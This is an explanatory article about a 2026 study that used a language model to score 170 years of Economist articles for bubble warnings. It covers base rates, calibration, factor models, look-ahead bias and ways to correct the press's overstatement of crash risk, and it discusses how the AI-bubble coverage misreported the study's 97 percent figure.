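# What intense press warnings of a stock market bubble predict: the London Business School and Cambridge study and the AI-bubble coverage of 2025–2026

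## The finding and the ideas needed to read it

A stock market bubble is a period in which share prices rise far above what companies' later earnings justify. Financial journalists often warn of bubbles, but most readers have little basis for judging whether a particular warning deserves attention. In November 2026 three economists offered a way to judge. Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge, used a large language model (an AI system that processes text) to score about 170 years of articles in the British weekly *The Economist*. They then compared the strength of the warnings with the record of past bubbles and later market returns.

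The researchers found that the press warns too much, but that the strength of its warnings still carries information. Grotteria summarized this in Wilkins (2026), *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*: "The press cries wolf all the time. But sometimes, the wolf does come." On average, the articles imply about a 20 percent chance that the market will collapse within six months, around four times the historical frequency, according to an extract from an early news account published in Roush (2026), *Business journalists and bubbles*. When journalists warn much more intensely than usual, the market is more likely to be in a bubble, and returns over the next year tend to be weaker.

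### How the study became public

The study is a working paper, a draft that researchers circulate before a journal accepts it, and is available on SSRN, an online archive for such drafts. Marco Grotteria is an assistant professor of finance at London Business School. His staff profile lists asset pricing and macroeconomics among his fields. It also lists a 2022 paper on "Fedspeak", the public talk of US central bankers, so he had tried to get market information out of words before this study.

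Toby Nangle wrote about the paper in the *Financial Times* in mid-November, and Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published Roush's extract from his article on 18 November. Nangle reported that financial journalists do rather better than the "bunch of Chicken Littles" he joked one would expect. The full title of Roush's post ends in "A good predictor", which covers only the half of the finding most favourable to journalists.

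A week later, on 25 November, London Business School published an article by Grotteria and Othen (2026), *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, which shifted the emphasis from the record of the press to the state of the market. Its summary gives a 97 percent likelihood of an AI bubble and includes advice that leaders should prepare for a crash. Within a week, news sites in several countries had repeated the figure. Some of them relied on one another's reports, so the repetition is not additional evidence for the figure. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), an AI-written Swedish report, took its account from the Swedish outlet EFN, which had relied on the American broadcaster CNBC. In Ukraine, 24 Канал's *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026) retold Wilkins's article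 from the American site Futurism.

### Bubbles and crashes

In a bubble, assets trade at prices "not justified by their underlying fundamentals", in the words of an article from the Chicago Fed, one of the regional banks that make up the US central bank. For a share, the fundamentals are the money the company will eventually earn for its owners. Suppose a house would rent for £12,000 a year, and it sells for £200,000 one spring and for £1 million two years later, with the rent unchanged. The second buyer pays £1 million because they expect to sell the house for even more, not because of the rent.

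A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. Shares in the Mississippi and South Sea companies went through a bubble and then a crash. According to the Chicago Fed, they rose about tenfold within months, in 1719 and 1720 respectively, then lost between 70 and 90 percent of their peak value over several months. Bubbles and crashes can also happen separately. A war or a bank failure can cause a crash in a reasonably priced market, and prices in an overpriced market can stay flat for years while earnings catch up.

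Grotteria and his co-authors used a list of 22 past bubbles in ten countries, according to Techkoll. Press accounts of the paper refer to a major collapse within six months but do not specify how far prices must fall to count as a crash. A fall of 20 percent is far more common than a fall of 50 percent, so any comparison between the warnings and the crashes that followed depends on the threshold the study used.

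Some economists define a bubble by the way it ends. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*, William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler count a boom as a bubble only if a crash then reverses the gains. They find that bubbles are "extremely rare" in US data from 1792 to 2024. By their definition, nobody can observe that a market is in a bubble today, only predict that the boom will end in a crash. Lists of historical bubbles have a milder form of the same problem, because historians compile them knowing how each boom ended.

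### How a signal can exaggerate and still be useful

The base rate of an event is how often it happens over the whole record. If it rains in a town on one day in five, the base rate of rain is 20 percent, which is a sensible guess for anyone who has not seen a forecast. In the study, the base rate of a major market collapse within six months is 5.7 percent, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网.

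Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred mornings and it rains on about seventy of those days, the forecaster is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, with a signal that is higher when the event is present than when it is absent.

A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, and vice versa. In the town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the forecast is the same before wet days and dry ones. A second forecaster might give a 60 percent chance before every dry day and a 90 percent chance before every wet day. She is badly calibrated, since she predicts far more rain than falls, but her discrimination is perfect, and anyone who noticed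 the pattern could use her forecasts to tell which days would be dry.

On the study's evidence, the financial press often warns of a bubble when there isn't one, but its warnings tend to be more intense when there is. Readers can therefore learn more from how intense the warnings are than from the fact that they appear. To do so, they need to know how intense the warnings normally are, and they need enough past bubbles to check that intense warnings and bubbles really did go together. Grotteria and his co-authors use past press coverage to establish the normal level and a list of historical bubbles to check the link. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, they write that a bubble becomes "much more likely" once the warnings climb far beyond their usual level.

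The base rate also affects how much a loud alarm should worry the family. In an invented example, there are fires on 10 of 1,000 days. The alarm is loud on 8 of those 10 days and on 99 of the 990 days without a fire. There is therefore a fire on 8 of the 107 loud days, or about 7.5 percent. That is more than seven times the usual 1 percent, but the house is still probably not on fire when the alarm is loud. Market collapses are also uncommon, so a crash can be much more likely than usual and still be improbable.

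The comparison fails in one respect, because a family can see whether the kitchen burned, but deciding whether a boom was a bubble takes judgement. Scholars who agree on all the price data can still disagree about it.

### Three questions that coverage of the study confuses

Much of the coverage conflates three claims: that the market is in a bubble, that it is about to crash, and that it is heading for a year of below-average returns.

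The 97 percent figure concerns only whether the market was in a bubble in September 2026. The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, states that none of the study's bubble figures measures the probability of an imminent crash. Other writers dropped the distinction. Wilkins reported the number correctly but added that, if it is right, the implosion may already be under way. That is Wilkins's inference, and none of the passages the article quotes from the paper supports it. The 24 Канал article starts from Grotteria's remark that journalists are now warning more loudly than usual and concludes that the bubble exists and will burst very soon. Reporters are not solely to blame, because the title of the article that Grotteria himself co-wrote for London Business School also refers to the bubble bursting and a major collapse to come.

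Technology shares were falling when the coverage appeared, and 中财网 reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak. A study about bubbles must have been easy to mistake for a study of that fall.

Bubbles can last, so a market in a bubble is not necessarily close to a crash. *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, an article in the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, draws this lesson from a paper by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on individual American stocks that soared and then collapsed. It argues that even an investor who could identify a bubble with certainty should not expect a drastic fall any time soon. The stocks in the paper more than doubled within a year, and each then fell by at least half at some point in the next 24 months. A stock could meet those conditions and still rise for another year first, in which case an investor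 who correctly identified the bubble but bet on a collapse within six months would have lost the bet.

Professional investors have made this mistake with large sums. *AI Bubble*, an investor guide from the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS), gives the example of Julian Robertson, who foresaw the technology bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before it burst. Michael Burry, famous for predicting the subprime collapse of 2007, had deep paper losses before he was proved right.

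Returns can be weak without a crash. If shares return 8 percent in a typical year, a year in which they return 2 percent is poor, even though investors still make a small gain. Conversely, a market may lose a third of its value in the spring and still end the year higher than it began. The study's forecast of weaker returns concerns what an investor earns over twelve months. It gives no date for a fall and does not imply that there will be one.

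For most readers, whether the market is in a bubble matters mainly as a clue to whether it will crash and what shares will return. Somebody who must sell shares in March to pay for a house needs to know about the risk of a crash. A pension trustee deciding how much to keep in shares cares more about returns over the coming year and beyond. Knowing that the market is in a bubble helps either of them only to the extent that past bubbles have predicted crashes or returns.

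### Why economists doubt that anyone can spot a bubble in advance

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, is the best-known sceptic. Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* excerpts a 2013 *Planet Money* podcast interview in which he said, "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly," and challenged other economists to predict the next bubble. He complains that people apply the word after prices have fallen, when it is easy, and that it means little unless somebody can apply it beforehand.

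The difficulty is that investors often have good reason to be excited, as Greenwood, a Harvard professor who has worked on Fama's challenge for years, accepts. A new technology may justify a very large rise in the share prices of the companies that own it, and during the rise nobody has yet seen the earnings that would show whether it does. According to 中财网, Grotteria and his co-authors likewise stress that AI has great productive potential and that investors are still working out what it is worth.

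*Bubbles for Fama*, by Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, replied to Fama's scepticism by examining booms in the share prices of whole industries. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler have since extended that analysis through 2024 and repeated it on American industries from 1871 to 1938. They conclude that booms do not reliably predict crashes. Booms do predict higher volatility, meaning larger swings in both directions, so an investor who sells because prices have shot up may escape a large loss or miss a large gain.

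This is a serious obstacle to finding bubbles from prices alone. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis look at language instead, on the theory that journalists notice things prices leave out, such as reckless borrowing or many new investors who have never seen a bad year. To meet Fama's challenge, they would have to show that the warnings became more intense before prices fell, and that a reader at the time could have noticed the change without knowing what came next.

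## Measuring how strongly the press is warning

Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis built a monthly bubble index from articles in *The Economist*. Wilkins reports that they began with about 796,000 articles and used a language model to pick out the roughly 468,000 that discuss financial markets in any depth. The model scored each of these for signs of a bubble, and three statistical models then weighted the scores to produce the index.

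Techkoll dates the articles from 1843, the year of the magazine's first issue, to 2013, which is probably where the "170 years" in the headlines comes from. The articles average about 390 a month, of which about 230 passed the filter. That proportion is high for a magazine that also covers elections and wars, but *The Economist* began as a paper for businessmen, and in the 1840s its full title included the words "Bankers' Gazette" and "Railway Monitor".

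The filter keeps unrelated news from distorting the index. When a war fills most of the magazine, fewer articles are about shares, so an index based on every article would fall even if financial journalists were as worried as before. But the filter may also remove useful evidence. An article about lax mortgage lending in Florida might hardly mention financial markets, yet it could be one of the earliest signs of trouble.

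### What the language model looks for

According to 中财网, the language model identified four kinds of language: excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. Wilkins adds that the scores cover the presence of specific financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories.

The index seems to measure how closely a month's articles resemble the coverage of a bubble, which includes euphoria as well as warnings. A cheerful article about waiters who have made a fortune in railway shares describes euphoria without warning anyone. A high reading could therefore come from alarmed editorials, excited reports of easy money, or both.

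A language model can take account of the whole passage, while simply counting the word "bubble" would give very unreliable results over 170 years. The count would miss many warnings by Victorian writers, who often called a speculative boom a "mania", and it would treat a modern columnist who writes "this is not a bubble" as warning of one.

The difference may explain an apparent conflict with other research. The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025) describes a study called *Bubble Beliefs*, apparently the Stolborg and Greenwood paper on soaring stocks, which found that the media almost never used the word "bubble" during past booms that ended in busts. A language model can detect descriptions of reckless borrowing and absurd prices that don't use the word, so an index of bubble talk could still be useful even though a simple word count would be nearly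 useless. One case in *Bubble Beliefs* is a single company, Yahoo! in 1999, and a magazine can worry about the whole market for months without calling any one company's shares a bubble.

Scores of this kind depend on the language model and the wording of its instructions. Researchers usually check the scores by having people score a sample of the articles and comparing the results. Journalists who covered the paper have not identified the model or its instructions, and they mention no comparison with human readers. Wilkins calls the model "specially-trained", which could mean that the researchers trained it further on articles somebody had already scored. In that case, the choice of those articles would affect the whole index. It could also just mean that they gave the model detailed instructions.

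The articles also supplied a second measure, the press-implied crash probability, which is the likelihood, as suggested by the coverage, of a major collapse within six months. Few journalists put a number on their fears, so a person or program has to decide whether "a reckoning cannot be far off" means 15 percent or 50 percent. Some of the exaggeration in the study may therefore come from this conversion rather than from the journalists. The problem affects the bubble index less, because its users only need to compare one month with another.

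### From separate articles to one monthly figure

Other economists have built monthly series from a language model's answers. Leland Bybee proposed using such models instead of surveys to generate beliefs about the economy. He told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that he had a model predict whether measures such as industrial production and the S&P 500 index of large American companies would rise or fall, with "uncertain" as a third possible answer, and then combined the answers by month. The resulting expectations for share returns closely tracked those in surveys of people over roughly the past 20 years.

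Bybee's result is encouraging for the *Economist* study because it suggests that many crude answers can add up to a sensible series. But it doesn't test bubble scores. Bybee could compare his series with surveys of human investors, which isn't possible for the railway boom of the 1840s because nobody surveyed investors then.

How the article scores are combined also matters. Suppose a month has 200 financial articles, and 10 score 8 out of 10 for bubble language while the rest score 1. The average is 1.35. If the number of alarming articles rises to 30, the average rises to 2.05. A total would rise too, but it would also double if the magazine published twice as many articles with the same mix of scores, so an average is safer over a period this long.

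Averaging can also hide warnings about a single country. *The Economist* covers markets all over the world, and the researchers' list of past bubbles spans ten countries. If only Japanese shares are wildly overpriced, a few intense articles about Japan may barely change an average that includes 200 articles about everything else. Separate averages for each country would avoid this, but they would be more erratic because each would rest on fewer articles. Press reports of the study do not specify which method the researchers chose.

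### Three ways to weight the scores

Each month now has a separate score for each kind of language, and the scores will not always move together. For example, worries about valuations may rise while regulators keep quiet. The researchers used three statistical models to weight the scores. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency's Chinese service, identifies one of them as a dynamic factor model.

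A dynamic factor model extracts one slowly moving common signal from many noisy series. Imagine a house with a cheap thermometer in every room. One is near a draughty window and another is above the oven, so none of them is reliable. If all the readings creep up over a week, however, the house is almost certainly getting warmer. The model looks for the same kind of shared movement in the scores. Its basic form has two equations:

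xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the first equation, xᵢₜ is score *i* in month *t*, such as the euphoria score for March 1999, and fₜ is the common signal in that month. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the score usually moves with the signal, and eᵢₜ is the part specific to that score, such as the effect of a single article with unusually excited language. In the second equation, each month's signal depends on the previous month's. When φ is close to 1, the signal changes slowly. The term uₜ is the part of the signal that doesn't carry over from the month before.

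The computer estimates the loadings and the signal together from the scores alone, by finding the values that best account for how the scores have moved. Scores that tend to rise and fall with the others receive more weight, and erratic ones receive less.

The choice of weights can greatly change the result. In an invented example, the scores for speculation and valuation worries are both three standard deviations above their usual levels, which is very high, while the scores for regulatory warnings and euphoria are normal. Weighting all four equally gives a reading of 1.5. If the first two scores carry most of the common signal, a model might instead give them 45 percent of the weight each and the others 5 percent each, which produces a reading of 2.7 from the same articles.

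Something like this must explain why the dynamic factor model gave 97 percent for September 2026 and the other two models gave about 40 percent. Reporters have not described those two models beyond Wilkins's remark that all three weight the scores differently.

A slow-moving signal suits the subject, because bubbles usually last for months or years and one alarming issue of a magazine is weak evidence, but it may lag behind a sudden change. Many researchers also estimate each month's signal using data from later months, which gives a smoother and more accurate history but which a reader at the time could not have done. If the study's historical index does this, it will make past bubbles look easier to spot than they were.

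The signal is not yet a probability. It might stand at 2.7, and that number means nothing until somebody compares it with the record. A common method is to fit an S-shaped curve to past months that historians have classed as inside or outside a bubble:

bubble probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bfₜ))

Here *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the record, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The probability rises from near zero for low signals to near 100 percent for high ones. The curve may be steep in the middle, so a modest difference in the signal can move the probability from 40 to 80 percent. Whatever conversion the researchers used, a bubble probability depends on which past booms they counted as bubbles as well as on what journalists wrote.

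### The missing years after 2013

Techkoll and Sputnik both report that the 796,000 articles end in 2013, before the AI boom began, yet the study gives a reading for September 2026. Sputnik's report uses the Chinese verb 推算, which can mean "calculate" or "project", so readers could think the researchers only extended the old series forward.

They must also have used articles published after 2013, because without new articles the signal from a dynamic factor model of the kind described above fades towards its average. September 2026 is 153 months after December 2013. Even if 98 percent of the signal carried over from each month to the next, less than 5 percent of its 2013 value would be left, too little to produce one of the highest readings on record. Grotteria's remark that journalists are now warning louder than usual also depends on recent articles.

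The researchers must therefore have scored newer text, but press reports do not identify it. Later issues of *The Economist* would be the natural choice, though the researchers might have used the magazine's website, which carries material that never appeared in print, or other publications.

Changing the source of articles can shift the index even when neither the market nor journalists' level of worry has changed. Suppose the printed magazine averages 2.0 on some measure of bubble language, and the average usually moves by about 0.5 either way. If articles from the new source score 0.4 higher because they are shorter and punchier, the index will jump by most of a normal swing in the month of the change.

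The best protection is to score both sources over a shared period, say 2008 to 2013, find the usual difference between them and subtract it from the later years' scores. Comparing each source only with its own average would be riskier, because the new source covers less than 13 years, several of them during the AI boom. Intense coverage of the boom would raise that average and make the latest readings look more normal than they are.

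Reporters do not mention either adjustment. The omission matters little for the study's results on older bubbles, which rest on the archive up to 2013. It is the most important missing detail for the 97 percent figure, because every article behind that figure dates from after the break.

### Hindsight inside the language model

When a language model scores old news, its scores may reflect what happened later, because its training text includes histories of the famous crashes. Suppose it scores an August 1929 article about New Yorkers borrowing money to buy shares. Its training text includes many accounts that connect this borrowing to the Wall Street crash, which began that October, so it may give the article a higher bubble score than it would give the same words about an unfamiliar year.

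This is look-ahead bias, the error of judging a date using knowledge from after it. It would make the index look better than it is. Readings during past bubbles would be high partly because historians later called those periods bubbles, so comparing the index with the historians' list would partly test the model's memory. An investor using the index in 2026 can't benefit from this, because the model has no accounts of what happens next.

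The bias would weaken the reason to care about a high reading, which is that readings were high during earlier bubbles. It would not necessarily make the 2026 reading too high. It could even make that reading look low by comparison, because hindsight would raise the scores for 1929 or 1999.

The study's average crash probability of 20 percent shows that the model was not simply reproducing known outcomes from its training data. If it had been, it would have given very low probabilities to the many months that no crash followed, and its average would have been close to the base rate of 5.7 percent. The training data may still have raised its scores for famous years.

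Another result is consistent with the suspicion of hindsight. According to 中财网, the index is more accurate for the dot-com bubble than for bubbles in general. Hindsight would produce that pattern, because far more text exists about the dot-com bubble than about an obscure Victorian boom. But an index free of hindsight would produce it too, because the dot-com bubble was enormous and journalists wrote about it constantly, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

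To limit how much a model's knowledge of later events affects its scores, researchers can remove dates and the names of people and companies from each article before the model scores it. This takes little work, but the model can still tell that an article about radio shares and brokers' loans is from the 1920s, and removing too much may destroy the meaning. Researchers can also tell the model to ignore everything it has learned about later events, but they cannot be sure that it does.

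A more thorough remedy is to use a language model trained only on text from before the article appeared. A model whose training text ends in 1928 cannot be influenced by knowledge of the 1929 crash. But much less text is available to train such a model, so it will probably interpret articles less accurately, and a study that covers 170 years would need a long series of them.

Researchers can also test for the problem directly by removing the dates from articles and asking the model to guess the year of each. If the index works only with articles that the model dates correctly, its success probably comes from the model's memory of later events. Alternatively, researchers can confine the test to months after the model's training ended, which rules out hindsight. For a recent model, however, those months might amount to a year or two and contain no finished bubble.

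The wording of the question also matters. A model can answer "Does this article describe people borrowing to buy shares?" from the article alone, but it may draw on everything it has learned to answer "How likely is a crash?" The four kinds of language that 中财网 lists are closer to the first type of question, so the bubble index is less vulnerable than the press-implied crash probability. Journalists' accounts of the paper do not mention any of these precautions or tests, so the study's historical results deserve somewhat less weight.

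Older methods of analysing text can avoid hindsight more easily. *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes* (Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2021) uses a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together, to trace economic stories through seven million *New York Times* articles over 150 years. A topic model starts with no knowledge of history, and researchers can re-estimate it for each date using only the articles published by then. This lets it follow changes in the meaning of words without using later information, and Mai and Pukthuanthong designed their estimates to do both. However, because a topic model works from patterns of words, it is poor at recognising irony, denial or a carefully qualified warning.

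### What one magazine can miss

Mai and Pukthuanthong repeated their analysis with two million articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, covering 130 years. Their overall index of economic stories predicted returns in both newspapers, but talk of stock bubbles predicted lower future returns only in the *Journal*. They conclude that the media fit their stories to their readers.

That result supports Grotteria and his co-authors, because it also links more talk of bubbles to weaker returns, using a different newspaper and a different technique. It is also a reason for caution, because a researcher who had looked only at *The New York Times* might have concluded that bubble talk does little to predict returns.

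In the same study, talk of panic predicted *higher* returns. Investors tend to panic after prices have fallen, when shares may already be cheap, whereas they worry about bubbles when shares are expensive. In an index that mixed the two kinds of fear, their effects could cancel out. The language model therefore needs to distinguish articles about an overpriced market from articles about a crashing one, which is hardest when prices have just started to fall after a boom and journalists are writing about both.

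Using one magazine has benefits. *The Economist* has appeared every week since 1843, and its readers have always included investors and business people. Its articles rarely carry a byline, and the editors cultivate a common voice, so one columnist is less likely to dominate. An average across hundreds of newspapers could move when titles opened, closed or changed owners.

But the index draws only on *The Economist*, so the magazine's biases can distort it, and the study's conclusions about "the press" are, strictly speaking, conclusions about that magazine. If an editor is unusually suspicious of financiers, the index may run high for a decade. The magazine has long favoured free markets, which may affect how it covers speculation and regulation. Because it is based in London, its writers presumably noticed a boom in British railways sooner than one on the other side of the world.

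London Business School's *New research analysing 200 million news pages featured by Financial Times* describes work by Svetlana Bryzgalova, Mayukh Mukhopadhyay and others that measures 170 years of American economic sentiment. The large number of pages let them produce separate figures for individual states, and they found that news sentiment moves ahead of economic growth and employment. One editor's temperament would have little effect on such a broad measure. However, it tracks the general economic mood, which can be very good during a bubble.

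Two other projects focus specifically on bubbles. In *Bubbles Talk* (2023), Chen, Bredin and Potì used theories of how investors' beliefs feed a bubble to choose which features of market stories to measure. *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (2025) combines the sentiment of news articles with economic data to predict bubbles in the S&P 500.

The second project's researchers identify bubbles by statistically testing prices for growth that feeds on itself, rather than relying on historians' judgment. In simplified form, they test whether ρ is greater than 1 in the equation pₜ = ρpₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where pₜ is the price in period *t* and eₜ is random movement. If ρ is 1.02, each period's price tends to be 2 percent above the last one, and the gains compound. The test is objective, and investors can apply it while a boom is still under way. Like other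 methods that rely on prices alone, it can misclassify a justified boom as a bubble.

Hindsight can affect even this more mechanical method. The researchers tested their predictions with k-fold cross-validation, in which a computer divides the data into several parts, fits a model to all but one and uses it to predict the one left out. When the part left out is 2008, the model may be fitted to data from 2009 and later years. The procedure shows whether a pattern holds across the record, but an investor in 2008 would have had data only from earlier years.

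Publications also differ in how alarming their language normally is, which limits how far the *Economist* results apply elsewhere. A newspaper that often predicts disaster may use stronger language in a calm year than *The Economist* does in a bubble. Applying the method to another publication therefore requires a long run of its own articles for comparison.

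## Correcting for the press's habit of overstating crash risk

Articles in *The Economist* imply, on average, a 20 percent chance of a collapse within six months, while 中财网 and Sputnik report a historical frequency of 5.7 percent. In the *Financial Times* article that Roush excerpts, Nangle writes that the implied probability never falls below 12 percent and that bubble warnings appear in every month of the 170 years.

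Even in its calmest month, the magazine's coverage implied a 12 percent risk of a crash, more than double the usual risk. This is the clearest sign of bias, because a forecaster who guessed badly but without bias would be too gloomy in some months and too relaxed in others.

The 5.7 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on few events. It means that about 116 of the 2,040 months in the 170-year period were followed by a collapse within six months. If each collapse accounts for the six months before it, there were only about 19 collapses. With so few, the same underlying risk could easily have produced 11 or 27 by luck, which would put the base rate anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. But even 8 percent is below the lowest press-implied figure, so luck can't explain the gap between the base rate and the press-implied figures.

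Different definitions of a collapse might explain more of it. If the researchers counted only falls of 40 percent, say, while the magazine's writers had falls of 20 percent in mind, the writers would look more alarmist than they were.

Warnings appeared every month, but this would be likely even if few articles contained them. An average month had about 230 financial articles. If only one in 20 contained a warning of some kind, a typical month would have 11 or 12 warnings, and a month with none would almost never occur.

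### How prose becomes a percentage

A common way to get a probability from text is to ask a language model what chance of a collapse each article suggests, then average each month's answers. The result can be too high even if the journalists are level-headed.

Leaving out articles that don't mention a crash can make well-calibrated coverage seem to overstate the risk. Suppose a magazine publishes 230 financial articles in a month, of which 30 discuss a possible crash and imply a 25 percent chance of one, while the other 200 don't mention it and imply a 3 percent chance. The average across all 230 is 5.9 percent, almost exactly the historical frequency, but a researcher who counted only the 30 would get 25 percent.

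Journalists also tend to leave out dates. A columnist who writes that "this will end in tears" may be thinking of the next three years. If the columnist believes there is a 50 percent chance of a crash in that time, and the risk is constant, the chance in the first six months is about 11 percent. A language model that ignores the missing date may record 50 percent for those six months.

Even random misreading raises the average estimate when the true figure is low. Suppose each article in a batch implies a 5 percent chance of a crash, and a model's estimates are off by ten percentage points, equally often in each direction. Half the estimates will be 15 percent. The other half would be minus 5 percent, but a probability can't be negative, so they become zero. The average is then 7.5 percent, one and a half times the true figure.

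Reporters haven't described how Grotteria and his co-authors dealt with any of this. The researchers could measure the inflation by testing the model on articles whose writers gave explicit odds. Readers who only want to use the warnings have less need to know whether the inflation comes from the model or the journalists, provided it stays about the same from month to month, because a single correction can then remove all of it.

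### A worked correction

The following illustration uses the study's published averages, but the correction is not the study's own.

The obvious ways to correct the readings fail. Subtracting the average excess of 14.3 percentage points would turn the lowest reading, 12 percent, into a negative probability. Dividing every reading by 3.5 would avoid that, but it would cap the corrected probability at 29 percent, even if the press were certain of a collapse.

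Statisticians usually make such corrections to the odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.25 and a probability of 5.7 percent gives odds of about 0.060. To get from the first to the second, one multiplies by 0.242. Multiplying the odds by a fixed number is the same as moving their logarithm, the log-odds, by a fixed distance:

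log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(press) − 1.42

A reading of 40 percent has odds of 0.667. Multiplying by 0.242 gives 0.161, which converts back to a probability of 0.161 / 1.161, or about 14 percent. The lowest reading, 12 percent, becomes about 3 percent. When the press-implied probability doubles from its average to 40 percent, the corrected chance of a collapse more than doubles, from about one in 18 to one in seven, but a collapse remains unlikely.

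The 40 percent crash reading here is hypothetical. It is unrelated to the bubble probability of about 40 percent that two of the study's models produced for September 2026, and this formula is not meant for bubble probabilities.

A constant shift is an assumption. It means that journalists exaggerate by the same factor, in odds, whether they are calm or frantic. They might instead exaggerate most when they are frantic, in which case a jump in the warnings would mean less than it seems to. Or they might have a high resting level of gloom and raise it only for very good reasons, in which case a jump would mean more. A more flexible formula allows for this by multiplying each reading's distance from the average, in log-odds, by a number *b*:

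log-odds(corrected) = −2.81 + b × (log-odds(press) + 1.39)

The two constants are the log-odds of 5.7 and 20 percent, so an average reading always becomes 5.7 percent. When *b* is 1, the formula gives the constant shift.

| Press-implied crash probability | Corrected, b = 0.5 | Corrected, b = 1 | Corrected, b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
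| 30% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 15% |
| 40% | 9.0% | 14% | 30% |

The same 40 percent reading could therefore mean a 9 percent or a 30 percent chance of a collapse. The three published figures (the average, the floor and the historical frequency) are not enough to determine which, because they show how much the press exaggerates overall but not whether its stronger warnings came at more dangerous times. If *b* were zero, every reading would become 5.7 percent and the warnings would not help predict collapses. Estimating *b* requires a comparison with past episodes, and any estimate will be rough because there are only about 19 collapses to use.

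### Why journalists might warn too often

A journalist can have good reason to warn of a crash that probably won't come, because readers soon forget a false alarm but remember who called the market sound just before a crash. If missing a crash harms a journalist's reputation ten times as much as a false alarm, warning makes sense whenever the chance of a crash exceeds one in 11, or about 9 percent. If a miss is more than about 17 times as harmful, warning makes sense even when the risk is at its historical average, so the journalist would warn most of the time.

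This journalist has no false beliefs about the market. A reader who takes the warning to mean "a crash is likely" has misunderstood it, like a patient who takes every cancer screening as a diagnosis. The pressure may be somewhat weaker at *The Economist* than at other publications because its writers seldom sign their articles, though the magazine has its own reputation to protect.

Dramatic stories also attract readers. In *Crash Narratives*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) examined when journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* turn to storytelling, which they measured by how closely the language of each news article resembled the tales of the Brothers Grimm. Journalists used more storytelling when the public was paying more attention to the stock market. The economists explain that the audience is wider and more varied at those times, and stories make financial news easier to follow.

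That finding casts doubt on the constant shift. If journalists add drama when the public is watching, they may exaggerate more in booms and panics than in dull years, so some of the rise in warnings during a boom would reflect the size of the audience. If this were the only effect, *b* would be below 1.

A third possibility is that journalists sincerely overestimate the risk, as people often do with rare and memorable events. Goetzmann and his co-authors cite research showing that selective memory can cause this. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. Journalists immediately compared it with 1929, and the *Journal* referred to the 1987 crash more than 2,000 times in the years that followed, or more than once a week. Journalists don't write anniversary articles about the many half-years in which little happened in the market,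 so a writer who judges the odds of a crash by the examples that come to mind will judge them too high.

Journalists may also be right about the danger of large losses but leave out the chance of large gains. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler found, in the work that Marginal Revolution excerpts, that booms make both more likely. A columnist who writes only about the losses will therefore mislead most readers, even if everything in the column is accurate.

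The available evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Fear of missing a crash and sincere overestimation could both produce a fairly steady excess, which a single correction would remove. If an appetite for drama grows with the audience, the excess would change over time and a single correction wouldn't remove it.

### Investors overestimate crashes too

Investors also overstate the risk of a crash. For decades the Yale economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors on how likely they think a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 is within the next six months. In an earlier analysis of the survey, Shiller, Goetzmann and Kim put the average answer at about 19 percent, very close to the 20 percent implied by the *Economist* articles.

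The investors' error is larger because they were asked about a rarer event. Two such crashes have occurred in about a century. The six months before each make up 12 of roughly 1,200 months, a base rate of about 1 percent.

The two averages may be close by coincidence, or because people who have to put a number on a vague fear tend to choose something like one in five. Or investors may get their fears from newspapers, and *Crash Narratives* offers some evidence for this.

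Its authors collected the *Journal*'s articles from the days after the 1929 and 1987 crashes, then measured how closely each day's news over more than 30 years resembled them. They used Doc2Vec, a program that turns each article into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles that use similar language. They trained it on articles published before the period under study, which limited look-ahead bias. The resemblance rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the 2008 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, although these events had little in common with 1987.

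The day after such coverage appeared, individual investors in the survey gave higher probabilities of a crash, but professional investors did not. Goetzmann and colleagues argue that real bad news should worry both groups about equally, so the difference suggests that the storytelling itself had an effect. Crash stories in an article's opening paragraph, the part people are most likely to read, also had this effect when the economists accounted for crash stories further down. When the survey invited investors to explain their views in their own words, their answers echoed the language of the press.

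One objection to this argument is that individuals might react to the paper because it brings them facts that professionals already have. Professionals follow markets all day on their screens, while many individuals learn of a fall from the next morning's newspaper. The result for opening paragraphs doesn't fully answer this objection, since journalists put their most important facts there too. Still, investors' own explanations echo the articles, which suggests that investors take more from them than news of price changes.

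If the press does influence investors, the match between the two averages isn't independent evidence that the danger is high. Investors who report worry in a survey may be worried because of the columns they read.

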